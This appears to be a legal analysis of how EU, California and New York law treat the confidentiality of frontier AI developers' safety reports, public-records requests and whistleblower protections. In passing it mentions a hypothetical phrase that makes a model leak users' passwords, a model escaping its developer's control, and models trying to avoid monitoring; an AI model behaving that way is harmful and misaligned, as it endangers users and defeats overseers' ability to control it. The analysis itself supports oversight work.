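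Article 78(1) of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, the national authorities that supervise AI products, the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and any other person involved in applying the Act. An outside expert whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model therefore has the same duty as an official.

The paragraph names five interests that they must protect in particular:

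- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The protection for business information does not apply in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protects some disclosures, including some by whistleblowers.

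Only the first of the five interests mainly benefits developers. Even if a developer agreed to the release of its Model Report, the AI Office might still have to keep it secret because it was evidence in an investigation or described a dangerous technique.

Two provisions of the Act apply Article 78 specifically to general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, Article 53(7) applies Article 78 to any documentation that authorities obtain under Article 53, "including trade secrets". Article 55(3) has the same rule for the additional duties on models with systemic risk. Recital (d) of the Code's Safety and Security chapter states that Article 78 also governs what signatories send. Without that recital, someone could argue that the AI Office does not obtain signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports under either article, because signatories send them under a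 voluntary code. Article 78(1) probably covers these documents anyway, because the AI Office obtains them in the course of its work.

### No right to withhold documents from the AI Office

Article 78 governs what authorities do with information once they have it, so a developer can't cite it to keep trade secrets from them.

The wording of Article 53 supports this reading. A provider's duty to give information to companies that build products on its model is subject to the need to protect trade secrets, but its duty to give technical documentation to the AI Office has no such condition. Legislators evidently expected the office to receive secrets, and Article 78 would have little purpose if it didn't.

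Article 78(2) helps developers by allowing authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. If the AI Office demanded every transcript from a year of testing when a sample would be enough, the developer could object that the request was too broad. But the developer could not accept the request as valid and then redact the commercially valuable parts of its answer.

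The paragraph refers to the risk posed by "AI systems", and the Act distinguishes a system from the general-purpose model inside it. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office may not request data about a model alone, but this argument is weak because accepting it would defeat the Commission's powers over models under the Act. The limit also applies only to what authorities request, so it has less effect on documents that signatories send automatically.

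### Security and deletion

Article 78(2) also requires authorities to have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures. It sets no technical standard for them, even though an unredacted Framework may describe how a developer protects its model weights.

Authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, but the Act doesn't set a fixed period. The AI Office could reasonably keep a Model Report while the model is on the market, and for longer if a developer uses that model as the safe reference for a newer one. Once the office deletes the report, nobody can obtain it from the office through a public-records request, though the developer may still have a record of its evaluations because it must keep its own documentation for ten years.

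Article 78 sets no penalty for an authority that leaks a document. The EU treaties bind officials to professional secrecy even after they leave their jobs. A company can also claim compensation from the EU for damage that EU institutions unlawfully cause, but compensation would not restore the secret.

### Sharing and public warnings

Authorities in the EU may share confidential information with each other. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page says the confidentiality duty is meant to support "trustful and constructive cooperation" between national and EU authorities. Sharing could put copies of a developer's documents in several countries, especially since Article 53 lets both the AI Office and national authorities request a model's technical documentation.

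Article 78(3) restricts onward disclosure, but it mainly protects police and immigration services. If disclosing information about certain high-risk systems used in policing, border control, immigration or asylum would jeopardise public and national security, an authority must first consult the authority that supplied the information and the organisation using the system. When police or immigration services develop such a system themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises and only inspectors with security clearance may see it. Frontier developers have no similar right to keep documents on site, and Article 78(3) does not require anyone to consult them before sharing information.

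Under Article 78(4), confidentiality does not affect authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. For example, if a developer reports in confidence that a particular phrase makes its model reveal users' passwords, the AI Office could still warn the public. The Act doesn't specify how much detail a warning may include. A sensible warning would name the model and tell users how to protect themselves, but leave out the phrase. Article 78(4) also preserves duties to provide information under national criminal law.

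Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary. It does not require the developer's consent, but the Commission or member state must first have an arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the exchange must comply with relevant international and trade agreements.

The AI Office would therefore need a confidentiality arrangement before sending a Model Report to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office is a disaster-response agency, so it may not count as a "regulatory authority". New York's office would qualify more easily because it is part of a financial regulator.

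### Requesting a developer's document from the Commission

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-records law, gives EU citizens and residents the right to request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. A journalist could therefore request a Model Report from the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A request to a national authority would come under that country's law instead.

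Article 78 does not automatically defeat such a request. In a dispute over the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the European Commission accepted that the platform law and Regulation 1049/2001 have equal status and that both apply. The AI Act is also an EU regulation, so the same reasoning should hold. To refuse access, the Commission needs to rely on one of the exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001, and three are especially relevant:

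| Exception | Example in a Model Report | Can a public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public security | A technique that helps someone make a biological weapon | No |
| Commercial interests, including intellectual property | An unpublished method of testing models | Yes |
| The purpose of inspections, investigations and audits | Evidence about a suspected breach of the Act | Yes |

If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. It normally has to examine each document to decide what the exception covers, and it may consult the company that wrote the document. With a Model Report, the Commission could release a general account of the safeguards while keeping the details of a test secret.

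### The presumption of confidentiality

The Commission does not have to examine each requested document individually if a general presumption of confidentiality applies. EU courts have accepted such presumptions for some kinds of files, including merger and state aid files. The requester, who has not seen the document, must then show why it should be public.

In December 2024, the European Commission (2024) adopted internal rules that list the documents it presumes to be confidential. The list includes documents from procedures under the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and "comparable administrative procedures". It doesn't name the AI Act, but the Commission would probably treat an AI Act procedure as comparable because it can demand information and impose fines under all three laws.

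Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, objects in *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* that no court had established a presumption for either of the two platform laws when the Commission adopted the list. An internal briefing note described the list as codifying existing case law but cited no judgment about those laws. The group also quotes Commission guidance acknowledging that the Commission refuses access to some kinds of file without individual assessment, even though the courts have "not (yet)" established a presumption for them. This practice makes it more likely that the Commission would do the same for AI files.

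The environmental law group ClientEarth challenged the European Commission's internal rules in court on 22 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025). Those rules can't add exceptions to Regulation 1049/2001, so a presumption of confidentiality for AI files would ultimately need the courts' approval.

### The dispute over X's risk report

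The closest precedent for requesting a Model Report concerns the social media platform X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, send the results to the Commission and later publish them with confidential information removed.

A journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk report in September 2023, before X had published it. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests. It opened a formal investigation into X the following month. In June 2024 it refused again, this time also citing the investigation and a general presumption of confidentiality. X published a redacted version in November 2024.

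The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found that the Commission committed maladministration by relying on a general presumption. The Ombudsman had recommended that the Commission examine the whole report, including the parts X had redacted, and release as much as possible, but the Commission declined. The decision came more than two and a half years after the journalist's request. It did not force the Commission to release anything because the Ombudsman's findings aren't legally binding, as MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes.

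The Commission argued that the report had become part of its file on X's compliance. It compared its investigation to a competition case, where files are presumed confidential, and said that releasing the report before X did could deprive X of its right to redact it. The Ombudsman replied that X could not expect complete secrecy for a report it had to publish. The Commission could consult X about sensitive passages, but it had to decide on them itself.

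The Commission would have a stronger case for withholding a Model Report, because developers don't have to publish the full report and can more reasonably expect it to remain confidential. But the Ombudsman's objection to refusing access without reading the document would still apply, because some pages of a Model Report are probably not sensitive.

### Proving an overriding public interest

The Commission and the Ombudsman also disagreed about the public interest. The Commission described wanting to understand a platform's risks, or to check whether it obeys the law, as a private interest. It argued that its own supervision best protected the public. The Ombudsman considered such scrutiny a public interest, and said it was becoming more important partly because AI tools are developing rapidly.

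In *Batchelor v Commission* (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026), a lawyer for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had requested 15 internal documents about the European Commission's decision to regulate ByteDance under the Digital Markets Act. The EU General Court accepted that transparency and good administration are public interests. But it held that general arguments for transparency are not enough, and that transparency has less weight in administrative procedures than in lawmaking. A requester has to identify a specific public interest and show precisely how disclosing the document would help protect it.

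The lawyer lost because releasing the documents could have harmed the Commission's defence in a related court case. The court therefore did not decide whether the exception for investigations applied, which leaves open whether the Commission can presume that files under the Digital Markets Act are confidential.

An AI researcher would probably fail by arguing in general terms that the public deserves to know about powerful models. A better request might concern a model that had already caused a serious incident. The researcher could ask for the section on the safeguard that failed and explain how hospitals using the model would use it to protect patients. Even then, the AI Office could argue that a public warning would protect patients equally well without releasing the report.

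### Requests to the AI Office so far

Three requests on AsktheEU, a website that publishes correspondence about access to EU documents, show how the Commission has handled requests about its AI work. None was for a developer's risk documents.

The longest exchange on AsktheEU began in December 2025, when the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked for papers about the drafting of the Code, including lists of participants, survey results and submissions on systemic risk. The Commission extended its deadline to 29 January 2026 and missed it. On 10 February, it proposed limiting the request to 15 documents. Carvalho objected that this would leave too little for research, and asked for a narrower set that still included hundreds of feedback forms. The Commission later sent three replies with a total of 17 attachments.

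In response to the AsktheEU request *AI Act presentation* (2025), the Commission extended its deadline, then released AI Office slides on how the AI Act interacts with other laws. In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale asked for every response to that public consultation, but the website doesn't record whether he received them.

The Commission has released some AI policy papers in response to requests, but slowly. This is weak evidence of how it would treat a Model Report, because slides and drafting papers contain far fewer commercial secrets.

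### Public-records exemptions in California and New York

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: incident reports, reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, and employee reports made under the law's whistleblower provisions. The state therefore doesn't have to weigh the public interest in a particular report or release its harmless parts. Requesters in the EU are in a stronger position because they can at least argue for partial access.

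California's constitution requires legislators to justify any law that limits public access to official documents. The Legislature justified exempting these reports by saying they could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets, but the exemption covers the whole report even if nothing in it would be dangerous to release.

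The New York State Senate text exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law, but the exemption for internal-use reports appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports "pursuant to" section 1421, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. California's version cites the section that contains its filing duty. New York's drafters probably copied California's structure and didn't update the reference when they put the duty in a different section.

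Read literally, New York's exemption covers no internal-use summaries, because it refers to section 1421, which doesn't require any. A journalist could use this argument to request the summaries, particularly since New York courts read exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law narrowly. The state would reply that the reference is an obvious error and that section 1422 requires a way to submit the summaries "confidentially". A court would probably accept this, since otherwise the exemption's words about internal use would have no effect. If it didn't, the state could still rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets and for information that could endanger someone's life or safety, but those would protect only the sensitive parts of a summary. Legislators could remove the doubt by correcting the section number in the exemption.

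### Access within state government

In both states, an exemption from public-records law lets an agency refuse a request but does not generally forbid it from releasing the document voluntarily. Both AI statutes therefore also require the agency to restrict access to internal-use reports. California's office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit them to staff with "a specific need to know", while New York's must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit them to staff "authorized to know". California's test is stricter because, under New York's, a manager could authorise an entire department whether or not everyone in it needed the information.

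Neither statute has a similar rule for incident reports, although a report on a model that escaped its developer's control could be just as sensitive. Neither requires the state to delete reports it no longer needs.

The states also differ in how they may share reports:

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state may pass on | Incident reports and employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
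| Who may receive it | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" |
| Risks to secrecy, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | The state "shall strongly consider" them | The office "may consider" them |
| Public-records protection for the recipient's copy | Not expressly addressed | Exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Law |

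Suppose an incident report describes a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired. California's office would have to seriously consider the risk of a leak before sending the report to a legislative committee. It could still send the report, but the duty gives it a reason to remove the technical details or wait for a repair. New York's office could send the report without considering the risk. Neither statute requires the state to notify the developer first or obtain a promise of confidentiality from the recipient.

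New York's wider list of recipients might include a foreign regulator, because the statute does not define "governmental entities". California's list includes no foreign authority.

The exemptions may not protect every copy. California's exemption applies only to the Public Records Act, but the state's Legislature answers requests under a separate law and would have to rely on that law's exemptions. Neither state can exempt a copy held by a federal agency from the federal Freedom of Information Act. That act has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency would decide whether to use it.

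### Anonymised annual reports

In California and New York, the public will learn about incidents mainly through annual reports. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. Both annual reports go to the Legislature and the Governor. New York's first report is due a year later and goes to the Governor and legislative leaders.

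The reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's must also protect the confidentiality of employees who made reports.

It will be difficult to keep developers anonymous if there are few incidents. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers might easily identify the developer in a report about a single incident, particularly if the press had already covered it. A regulator could avoid this by publishing only the total number of incidents, but readers would learn almost nothing about what went wrong from a total of one.

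California's reports also don't have to include anything about internal-use summaries, but New York's must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore describe patterns across several developers' summaries, such as a growing number of models that try to avoid monitoring, without naming the companies.

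## When employees may disclose confidential information

Officials in California and New York usually see only the published version of a redacted document, while some of the developer's employees have read the original. Most of these employees have signed confidentiality agreements, and a developer could dismiss or sue one who revealed the redacted text. A whistleblower carve-out lets employees make certain disclosures despite a confidentiality duty and protects them from punishment for doing so. California wrote one specifically for employees of AI developers, and the EU extended its general whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act. New York relies on its ordinary employment law.

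### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

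In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to seek the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting.

Between the two reports, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect reports of illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. SB 53 only partly addresses this objection.

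### Who counts as a "covered employee" in California

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

Someone who tests models for knowledge of biological weapons clearly qualifies, and a security engineer who guards model weights probably does too. The definition is harder to apply to a researcher who notices a dangerous ability while training a model, or to an in-house lawyer who approves redactions. The statute doesn't specify whether risk work has to be the employee's main job. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, which favours including people who do this work only part of the time.

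The Labor Code defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the incident-reporting rules do. Its definition covers models below the computing threshold and thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. An employee who manages the risks of a frontier developer's smaller models can therefore qualify.

SB 53's definition leaves out contractors, unpaid advisers, the staff of outside evaluation firms, and employees in sales, communications and most other roles. It doesn't mention former employees. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. Leaving them out of SB 53 creates a serious gap, because an outside tester may know better than anyone in the company that a redaction hides a bad result.

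### What covered employees may disclose, and to whom

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

- a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety;
- the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

A danger from catastrophic risk is hard to establish because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk so narrowly. Employees can also report a violation of the act, which requires no minimum level of harm. Violations include an unnecessary or unexplained redaction, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework.

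SB 53 imposes few direct safety duties, so a developer can do something worrying without violating it. If a company cut its testing period from six weeks to one, an employee could not report a violation unless the framework had promised longer testing or the company had misdescribed what it did. Otherwise, the employee would have to show that the change created a catastrophic danger.

The employee may disclose the information to:

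- the Attorney General, including through the state's existing whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

This list omits the press, legislators, outside researchers and foreign regulators, so these sections do not protect a covered employee who gives a newspaper an accurate account of a dangerous model. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services. Anyone, including an employee, can report a critical safety incident to that office, but section 1107.1 does not protect the person who does so.

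### Contracts and trade secrets in California

Under section 1107.1, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, policy or contract that prevents a protected disclosure. The word "enforce" means the ban also applies to agreements made before SB 53 took effect. The section has no exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee who reasonably believes that the unredacted text reveals a violation or a catastrophic danger can show it to the Attorney General, even if every redaction was lawful. The state's public-records law exempts the employee's report from disclosure.

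This ban would defeat a contract requiring a covered employee to get the company's permission before contacting federal authorities. If an employee had promised never to criticise the company, the developer couldn't use that promise against them for reporting a violation to the Attorney General. But section 1107.1 wouldn't stop the developer from using it against them for criticising the company in an interview.

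### The anonymous channel and the burden of proof

A large frontier developer must also provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

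An employee can use this channel with only a good-faith belief that something is wrong. The ban on retaliation protects only employees whose belief meets a stricter test, "reasonable cause". An honest employee with little evidence could therefore be entitled to use the channel but have no protection under section 1107.1 if the company identified them.

An employee who sues must first show that protected activity probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Under this demanding standard, a developer that dismissed an evaluator a week after the evaluator reported to the Attorney General would need much more than a vague complaint about poor performance.

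The employee can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding, the court must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes such orders as an addition to existing legal remedies. The court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

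SB 53's penalties cover only violations of its transparency rules, not retaliation. But its ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, not just the large ones. An employee of a smaller developer can therefore report a misleading statement with full protection, even though the Attorney General can't seek a penalty for the statement under SB 53.

### Other employees in California

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which is much older than SB 53, protects employees in every industry. If they reasonably believe that something violates the law, they may report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with it. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who fall outside its definition of "covered employee", including their right to report violations of SB 53.

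A communications officer who prepared a redacted transparency report could therefore tell the Attorney General that a redaction was unlawful. Section 1102.5 is broader than the new rules in one respect, because the officer could also tell the Office of Emergency Services. Covered employees can rely on both sets of rules.

But section 1102.5 does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no law. It also doesn't apply to an employer's confidentiality rules for trade secrets, or to action against employees who break those rules. This exception could cause trouble for anyone reporting a redaction, since the developer may already have told the public that the missing text is a trade secret. If that claim is false, the exception doesn't apply, but the communications officer may not be able to tell whether the claim is false. It would be safer to tell the Attorney General what kind of information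 the redaction hides, without copying the technical details.

Section 1102.5 does not cover independent contractors. They can still report to the authorities, but they need other law to protect them.

### New York's general whistleblower law

The New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblower protection, although some summaries list it among the Act's provisions. On this subject, the text only preserves rights that people have under other laws.

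New York's main whistleblower protection is section 740 of its Labor Law. It protects a worker who discloses, to a supervisor or a public body, something the worker reasonably believes violates a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Since a 2022 amendment, it has also covered former employees and individual independent contractors. This general law therefore protects some people California's specialised law leaves out, and it doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic.

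Before going to a public body, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. The worker can skip this step in some cases, for example if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and won't act. The last exception would probably cover a worker who suspects that managers approved a dishonest redaction.

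Public bodies include the Attorney General and the new office in the Department of Financial Services, but not newspapers. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue within two years for reinstatement, lost pay and, in serious cases, punitive damages. The RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations of the Act, but this doesn't prevent a worker's suit over retaliation.

Unlike California's law, Section 740 doesn't expressly ban contracts that prevent disclosure, require an anonymous channel, or make the employer meet a "clear and convincing" standard.

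### Federal protection

Since 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) has protected people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal.

The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. It helps an outside evaluator who reports an improper redaction to California's Attorney General, but the developer could still end the evaluator's contract, because the provision doesn't forbid retaliation. It also doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of a confidentiality agreement. A court might refuse to enforce an agreement that stopped someone from reporting illegal conduct, but the evaluator couldn't be sure of that in advance. The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to a journalist.

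Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains it. They can't recover punitive damages or attorney's fees under the federal trade-secrets act from an employee who wasn't given this notice.

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies, including the energy company Monolith Resources, which agreed in 2023 to pay $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards.

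The rule helps an AI employee only if the information concerns investors. A developer would not break securities law just by hiding a failed safety test from the public, but it might if it also misled investors about the model.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in May 2025, would close several of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Workers couldn't sign these rights away. Congress had not passed the bill by November 2025, when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports AI company employees who have concerns, called it "envisioned" in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). If the bill is still unpassed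 when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### When EU protection began

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the article, which is a single sentence, in *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*.

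Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. It is not among the provisions that took effect a year earlier, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the August 2026 date still stands for everything the July 2026 amendment did not postpone. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission had given the same date for protection against retaliation. Providers of general-purpose models therefore had duties under the Act for a year before the law expressly protected employees who reported a breach.

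AIWI argues that employees already had protection during that year, because the Directive covers product safety and the AI Act is a product-safety law. This argument is uncertain because the Directive's product-safety category covers only breaches of the EU laws listed in its annex. Employees who reported breaches of privacy or consumer law that year were in a stronger position.

National law can still cause problems for employees. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, so an employee normally sues under the national version. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch noted that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025, but the Commission had found weaknesses in several of them. They also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act. An employer in one of those countries might argue that national law doesn't yet cover the report. The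 employee could reply that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies without national legislation.

### Reports and public disclosures under the Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, protects many more people than California's law does. It covers employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, people who work for contractors and suppliers, former workers and job applicants.

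The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. A reasonable suspicion is enough. The Directive expressly covers information about attempts to conceal a breach, and it also covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules.

Someone can report a concern inside the company or directly to an authority. Under Article 6(4), a report to an EU body such as the AI Office qualifies for protection on the same terms as a report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch thought national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection, but they were writing before the AI Office opened its own channel.

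Unlike the American laws, the Directive also protects some disclosures to the public. The person must meet one of these conditions:

- they first reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time, which normally means three months;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
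- they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

An employee who learns that a released model reliably helps with a biological weapon could probably go public immediately under the second condition, but one who learns that a company filed a report late would have to go to an authority first.

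The Directive's burden of proof favours the employee more than California's. Once an employee proves that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the employer retaliated. In California, the employee must first show a link between the report and the harm. The Directive also prevents employees from signing away their rights.

### Trade secrets under EU law

Under Article 21 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, people who meet the directive's conditions do not violate any restriction on disclosure if they reasonably believe that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal a breach. This protection covers trade secrets (Article 21(7)). An authority that receives a trade secret this way may use or disclose it only as needed for proper follow-up.

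The necessity test limits how much an employee should hand over. To reveal that a company concealed a test result, an employee might need to disclose the result and the date of the test, but probably not the testers' prompting method. The Directive also keeps the rules on classified information and lawyers' confidentiality, and it doesn't excuse a separate crime such as hacking into a colleague's files.

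Article 5 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), requires courts to dismiss a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. It also protects free expression, including by the media, and disclosures that workers need to make to their representatives.

Article 5 doesn't require a person to use a particular channel or show a breach of the AI Act. If an employee gives a newspaper evidence of wrongdoing that breaks no specific rule, Article 5 could help them both. But it protects only against trade-secret claims, so the employer might still dismiss the employee. Koivula and Koch combine Article 5 with the Whistleblower Directive when they write that a whistleblower may disclose a trade secret only if this is necessary and serves the public interest. The public-interest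 test comes from Article 5, and the Whistleblower Directive doesn't impose it separately on people who meet its conditions.

### The Code and the Commission's reporting tool

The Code deals with whistleblowers in Measure 8.3, which commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues say signs of such a culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against people who give authorities information they reasonably believe is true about systemic risks.

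That second example covers information about any systemic risk, whether or not the company has broken the law, so its subject matter is wider than the Directive's. However, it is only an example of an indicator, which is weaker than a commitment. The AI Office could treat retaliation as evidence that a signatory was not following Measure 8.3, but an employee couldn't sue under the Code. The Code expressly leaves the Directive's obligations unchanged.

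In late November 2025, the AI Office opened a dedicated reporting channel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people with a professional connection to a provider can submit a report and documents anonymously, in any EU language, and then answer questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. The separate complaints form, which an employee could use by mistake, requires the sender's identity and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

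AIWI says that three staff members receive the whistleblower reports and that the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the tool's policies, praised these commitments but said it could not verify how well they work in practice. Until 2 August 2026, anyone reporting a breach of only the AI Act had to rely mainly on the tool's confidentiality.

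Americans can also use the tool, but that doesn't give them European protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch explain that EU law must govern the working relationship. In their view, this includes people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract. A covered employee in California who reports only to the AI Office also falls outside section 1107.1, because its list of recipients doesn't include foreign regulators.

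### An employee who suspects that a redaction hides a failed test

Suppose a large frontier developer that has signed the Code releases a model in February 2027. Its transparency report states that the model's safeguards "performed well" when testers sought help with dangerous pathogens. The developer has redacted the next sentence, explaining that it contains a trade secret. An employee has read the redacted sentence, which states that the safeguards failed in 12 of the last 40 attempts. The developer's framework allows no more than two failures.

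The employee has good reason to suspect several violations of SB 53. The failure rate doesn't reveal how the test works, so it is unlikely to be a trade secret, and omitting it makes the words "performed well" misleading. The developer may also have violated its own framework by releasing the model. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe these violations occurred, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

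The employee's protection depends mainly on their job and location:

| Person | Whom they can tell with protection | Main difficulty | Protection for going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator employed in California | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a covered colleague with authority to act | Few, if the evaluator keeps to this list | None under the whistleblower laws |
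| Communications officer employed in California | A government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act | The trade-secret exception in section 1102.5 | None under the whistleblower laws |
| Independent contractor in California | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but not from losing the contract | None under the whistleblower laws |
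| Engineer employed in New York | A supervisor, then a public body | The duty to try the supervisor first, unless an exception applies | None under the whistleblower laws |
| Researcher employed in France | The company, a national authority or the AI Office | Linking the redaction to a breach of the AI Act | Yes, under the Directive's conditions |

If the same events had happened in December 2026, the New York engineer could not have reported a breach of the RAISE Act, because the Act's duties would not yet have taken effect. The engineer could still have reported a substantial and specific danger to public health, or a violation of another law.

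The researcher in France can choose from the most channels but has a less obvious breach to report. The AI Act doesn't require the developer to publish the test result, and failing to publish a proper summary under the Code is not by itself a breach of the Act. If the full Model Report included the 12 failures, the AI Office already knows about them, and the researcher would have to argue that releasing the model with such weak safeguards breached the duty to mitigate systemic risk. If the developer left the failures out of the Model Report too, the researcher could report an attempt to conceal that breach from the AI Office.

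The case would be harder still if the developer used the model only within the company. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise solely from internal use. In California, a covered employee could report such a model, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development and use as well as its release.

The evaluator's report could be the only sign of a problem that California's Attorney General receives. The published note gives a plausible ground for the redaction, and no state official has the original. With a copy of the redacted sentence and the part of the framework that sets the limit, the Attorney General would have a specific reason to subpoena the test records.

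## How the US securities regulator handles redacted exhibits

The SEC has an express right to see redacted text, which officials in California and New York lack. Public companies have for decades redacted contracts they file with the SEC. Until 2019 they usually needed its permission, but now they can redact on their own judgment, and SEC staff may check the result. Researchers have studied redactions under both arrangements, whereas SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

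The rules mainly concern contracts that are "material", or important, to the company. According to *Redacted* (2023), an account of research on the subject from SMU's Cox business school, a company must announce such a contract within four days of signing it and file it then or with its next periodic report. A company preparing its first public share sale files its material contracts as exhibits, or attachments, to its registration statement.

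A contract can be material even if some of its terms aren't. Information is legally material if there is a substantial likelihood that leaving it out would affect the "total mix" of information available to investors. A supply agreement that brings in half a company's income is material, but the delivery address in it probably isn't. The terms that companies want to redact tend to be more revealing than an address. SMU Cox gives the example of the prices, quantities and ingredients in a sales agreement for an aloe vera gel.

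### Applying for permission to redact

The older procedure comes from two rules. Rule 406 covers registration statements and other filings under the Securities Act of 1933, and Rule 24b-2 covers the regular reports that companies file under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019), a staff guide, sets out the steps:

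1. The company files the contract publicly without the confidential passages. It marks each gap and states that it has filed the missing text separately with the SEC.
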